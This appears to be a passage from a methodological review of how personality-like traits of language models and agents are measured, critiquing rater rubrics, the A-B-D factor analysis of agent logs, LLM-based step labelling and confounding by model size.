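Training raters on a rubric raises their agreement partly by teaching them to ignore whatever the rubric leaves out. On the refusal scale, they would learn to ignore B's warnings and C's questions. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues object to a similar habit in research that measures psychological constructs in text, where most studies check only whether a program reproduces human codes. A program can reproduce those codes perfectly and still miss whatever the coders missed.

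Raters can agree on a score that doesn't reflect the trait they are meant to measure. Recognition stage was the most reliable scale in the delusion study, but its rubric lists clinical terminology among the signs of the third stage and puts references to wellbeing without a clear clinical framing in the second. Suppose a model tells the user that nobody is controlling his friends, that he has barely slept, and that he should ring his sister tonight. Four trained raters could all give this reply a 2, even though the model may have understood the situation very well.

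Sterna and colleagues added a check that needs no raters. They measured how close each answer was in meaning to the user's message that day, on the theory that a model drawn into the delusion stays close to what the user wrote. The similarity fell from .24 on first-stage days to .09 on fourth-stage days. This offers some support from a different method, but a reply full of clinical terms will also be less similar to the user's message, whether or not the model has judged the user's condition correctly.

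Clinicians who have never seen the rubric could provide a stronger check by reading the conversations and marking the day on which the model first seems to notice that the user is unwell. If their dates matched the stage scores even for models that avoid clinical language, the scale would probably measure recognition. If the dates matched only for models that use clinical language, the four raters, whose reliability was .948, would have been agreeing on how clinical an answer sounds.

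## Traits inferred from records of behaviour

Researchers can infer traits without questionnaires, and with much less human rating, by counting what models do during ordinary work. Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps by running commands, opening files and reading the results. Each run leaves a log of what the agent wrote and did. Psychologists seldom have such records of people, who may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them.

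The approach treats a trait as a summary of what someone repeatedly does. On this view, an agent is cautious if it often backs up files before changing them, asks before deleting anything, and takes similar precautions across many kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues use this idea in a method they call A-B-D ("Agent Behavioral-Data"). They find the dimensions first and then name them, without starting from a list of traits.

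### From 345,667 runs to 318 features

They collected 345,667 recorded runs from 21 public benchmarks. They excluded some of these, including runs that were too short to label and all runs by 49 models that appeared in only one type of task. They then drew at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task type and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models, covering 50 harnesses and 12 task types, such as software engineering, web browsing and dialogue.

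From each run they computed 318 candidate features:

- 211 functional features describe what the agent does. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled all 947,383 steps with ten categories, including planning, reasoning and executing. The features record how often each label occurs, which labels share a step, which label follows which, and where in the run each one falls.
- 107 linguistic features describe how the agent writes. After removing code and file paths, the researchers used LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

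### Removing the effects of task and harness

A harness can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the ten categories, compared 100 runs each of SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, two systems that repair software. The "executing" category made up 29.5 per cent of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3 per cent for HyperAgent. A model that mostly ran inside SWE-Agent might therefore seem to prefer acting to thinking.

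Zhao and colleagues remove such effects with a mixed model, fitted separately to each feature:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a constant, α and β are the shifts due to task type and harness, γ is the model's own deviation, and e is everything else. They subtract the estimated α and β from every value, which leaves the model's deviation and the remaining variation between runs.

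Suppose model A's behaviour is labelled as planning 40 per cent of the time in harness X and 25 per cent in harness Y, while model B's figure in Y is 20 per cent. Since A ran in both harnesses, the 15-point difference between its figures can be attributed to the harness, and comparing the models within Y shows that A plans 5 points more than B. If A had run only in X and B only in Y, nobody could separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Zhao and colleagues therefore drop harnesses that ran only one model.

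The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model equally. If an instruction to plan strongly affects model A but barely affects model B, subtracting the average shift leaves part of the harness's effect in model A's score.

### Three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a possible trait:

| Filter | Threshold | False trait it excludes | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
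| Stability: split each model's runs on a task into random halves and correlate the halves | .7, corrected for the halved sample | A habit that comes from a few unusual runs | 179 |
| Consistency: correlate the models' averages between pairs of task types | .3 on average | A habit that distinguishes models on one kind of task only | 118 |
| Discriminability: intraclass correlation, with runs grouped by model | .10 | A habit that all models show to about the same degree | 79 |

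Zhao and colleagues chose a correlation of .3 as their threshold because a person's trait score rarely correlates more strongly than that with behaviour in a particular situation. But the researchers average over several runs before correlating, which raises correlations, so their threshold is easier to reach than the human comparison suggests.

An ICC of .10 means that 90 per cent of the adjusted variance lies between runs of the same model. If one model is a standard deviation above the average model and another is a standard deviation below, then at this ICC a single run of the higher model would show more of the behaviour than a single run of the lower one only about 68 per cent of the time. Of the 31 functional features that survived, 12 have an ICC of .12 or less. The highest ICC in either group is .49, for how often a model writes "we".

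The .10 filter is reasonable for comparing models' averages over hundreds of runs, but lenient for predicting what an agent will do on a single occasion. The sample has about 348 runs per model, and if they were independent, each model's average would have a reliability of .97.

### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues averaged each surviving feature over each model's runs and ran separate factor analyses on the 31 functional and 48 linguistic features. They kept two functional factors, which explain 78 per cent of the variance in the functional features, and four linguistic factors, which explain 71 per cent of the variance in the linguistic features.

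| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Example of a high scorer | Example of a low scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
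| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

They repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out one task type each time. The functional factors were almost unchanged, with an average congruence of .99. The first three linguistic factors averaged .93 to .97. The absolutist factor was less stable. Its congruence fell to .61 without the software engineering tasks, and the factor disappeared without the dialogues.

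### One annotator for nearly a million steps

The functional factors depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels. To check these labels, one person labelled 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa between the person and the model was .30 pooled over all categories, but only .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, the two labels that largely define the planful and deliberate factors.

The model marked 22 of the 56 steps as planning and the person marked 11, and a kappa of .22 implies that both marked the same 7. For reasoning, the model marked 18 steps and the person 8, with only 4 in common. The check is too small to settle much, since the 95 per cent interval for the planning kappa runs from about −.1 to .5. It also used only one human annotator, so it can't show whether two people would have agreed better.

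Gao and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a kappa of .87 between two people for the ten categories. However, both had helped write the taxonomy, and they labelled 20 sentences from research papers about agents, which are much tidier than logs. Gao and colleagues say that fine-grained interpretation needs further validation.

Random labelling errors would do little harm here, because each model's scores average over roughly 12,000 steps, but averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on how a model writes. If GPT-OSS-120B labels "Next, I'll run the tests" as planning, a model that announces every command will look more planful than one that runs the same commands silently. Some developers also withhold their models' reasoning, so plans made there may not appear in the log. Withheld reasoning might help explain why 15 of the 18 OpenAI models in the published table score below zero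 on the planful factor. It can't be the whole explanation, because the low scorers include OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can record.

### What the names rest on

The planning features are also much less varied than their number suggests. Ten of the 31 functional features measure how often planning occurs overall, in each third of a run, and after each of six labels. If one model plans at random in 80 per cent of its steps and another in 20 per cent, planning will follow each label about 80 per cent of the time in the first model and 20 per cent in the second. The six label features then correlate almost perfectly but add no information to the overall frequency. Another nine features measure the frequency of reasoning in the same way.

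A factor analysis of these features was almost certain to find a planning factor and a reasoning factor. The congruence of .99 is also less impressive because the features overlap in the same way whichever task the researchers leave out. The word categories overlap too, because every "we" also counts as a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a function word.

Some of the factor names imply more than the features measure. Zhao and colleagues explain that "talkative" refers to sentence form, not length, so a model could write very little and still score high. "Responsible" describes a way of addressing the reader, so a model that says "please" and "we" could delete the wrong directory without lowering its score on this factor.

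"Planful" is the best-supported trait name, because the trait correlates at .38 with task success and planning should help an agent succeed. But the features measure how often the agent states a plan, not whether it follows one. A better test would be to compare the stated plans with the agent's later commands, or to ask people who have worked with several models which ones plan ahead.

Users report that agents differ in caution, but caution is not among the six factors. The factors depend on which labels were chosen, and none of the ten labels separates a careful act from a careless one, so the method had little chance of finding caution.

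The table of scores also contains an accidental retest. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a date in its name and once without, apparently because the researchers did not merge two names for one model. The two entries differ by .32 to .70 standard deviations on five factors, whereas two unrelated models would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the absolutist factor, however, one entry scores 2.38 and the other −.66. If both entries are the same weights, an absolutist score depends more on which runs went into it than on the model.

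### Eighty models from eleven developers

According to guidance from MacCallum and colleagues, 80 subjects are plenty for two factors with communalities this high. But the communalities are high partly because the features overlap, and the models are also related to each other.

The published table lists 78 models from 11 developers, including 32 from OpenAI and Anthropic. From this table, the intraclass correlation within developers, a measure of how alike one developer's models are, is estimated at about .48 for the planful factor and .33 for the responsible factor. The design effect for correlations reduces the 78 models to the equivalent of about 40 independent ones (78 / (1 + 6.1 × .48 × .33)), or somewhat fewer after allowing for the uneven numbers per developer. A sample of 40 independent models gives 80 per cent power to detect a true correlation of about .43.

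Zhao and colleagues correlated the six factors with Big Five self-reports and found an average absolute correlation of .11. The correlation between extraversion and the energetic factor, which should match, was .07. They interpret this as a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour, which Contreras also finds using human ratings of behaviour.

The reported p-values imply that this comparison included about 65 models. With 65 independent models and no true relation, chance would produce an average absolute correlation of .10, so the average of .11 is about what unrelated measures would give. However, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of .07 runs from −.18 to .31, which just includes .30, the value that Zhao and colleagues give for people. The interval would be wider if it accounted for some models being related.

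The correlations also do not show which measure is at fault. If Big Five scores mostly reflect response bias, as Meyer and colleagues found, even a perfect record of behaviour would correlate weakly with them.

### When model size looks like a trait

Two behaviours can correlate across models because something else affects both. Suppose model size correlates at −.70 with both refusing harmless requests and hedging. Refusing and hedging will then correlate at .49 (−.70 × −.70), even if they are unrelated among models of equal size. Holding size constant would reduce an observed correlation of .55 to .12, which is (.55 − .49) / (1 − .49). A researcher who ignored size might take the .55 as evidence of a trait such as "caution".

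*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this problem for abilities. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles covering logic, counting, sarcasm and similar skills. The scores correlated at .64 on average, and an ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. An earlier study of models from the same leaderboard had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size.

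For each set of puzzles, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − d)))

Here c is the score from guessing, a is how steeply scores rise with size, and d is how large a model must be before they rise. He then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. If the curve predicts 45 per cent for a model and it scores 60, its residual is +15. The residuals show which models do better or worse than their size predicts.

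The average correlation between the residuals was .48. The leading eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the largest dimension accounts for, fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

Size therefore accounts for part of the common dimension, but the eigenvalue fell by only a fifth. Kearns calls the dominant factor illusory because it splits into two large factors and a smaller one in his preferred model, which combines size with S-shaped curves. But the factor also splits, into shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, when he uses the curves without size, so the change of curve seems to explain most of the split. Kearns also says that his data can't support causal claims. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

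Zhao and colleagues control for task and harness but not for model size or age. Newer models are more planful (a correlation of .42 with release date), less responsible (−.68) and less energetic (−.53). The responsible factor also correlates at −.31 with task success. Release date could fully explain this figure if newer models succeed more often, since a correlation of .46 between date and success would be enough to produce it.

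Whether to adjust for model size or release date depends on the claim. "Claude Sonnet 4.6 states more plans than GPT-5.1" can be true whatever the reason, and adjusting for release date could hide a real difference. There is more reason to adjust when the claim is that several behaviours belong to one trait, because a shared history of training could explain why they occur together.

In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) tries to keep ability out of the measurements from the start. He fixed four dimensions in advance and gave ten small models the same purpose-built scenarios. To measure compliance, for example, he counted how many of five increasingly forceful objections it took before a model changed its opinion. Using the same scenarios for every model avoids most of the statistical adjustment that Zhao and colleagues need. Jeong reports that the dimensions are independent of size, but he had dropped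 a fifth, coherence, because larger models are more coherent. His models also range only from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and ten models are too few to rule out a substantial correlation with size.

### Why ability research has larger samples

Kearns's sample of 4,395 models is far larger than those in the trait studies described so far, which ranged from 10 to 244. Earlier ability studies were also smaller; Kearns describes samples of 29, 77 and 591. But data on hundreds of models are now easy to collect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took published scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the largest component accounted for 79.4 per cent among frontier models.

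An ability test has an answer key, so a program can mark it without a rubric or a judge. Kearns's scores come from a public leaderboard where every submitted model was given the same tests with the same software, and anyone can reuse the results. Trait researchers need complete logs or new answers from models, and then someone has to decide what counts as caution. If those labels are as uncertain as the ones for planning, adding more models won't make them more reliable.

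The larger samples also contain many near-copies. The 591-model study started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and removed the rest, mostly as redundant. Kearns's source covers 64 architectures. If models with the same architecture correlated at .50, his sample would estimate an average score no more precisely than about 128 independent models would (64/.50).

Large samples don't make every dimension trustworthy, either. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that on one programming benchmark, only the first two components recur across different subsets of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis of ability scores in which the second component was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. One developer's habits can therefore look like a general dimension. Zhao and colleagues left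 out one task type at a time but never one developer, so it is unknown whether the planful factor would look the same without OpenAI's 18 models.
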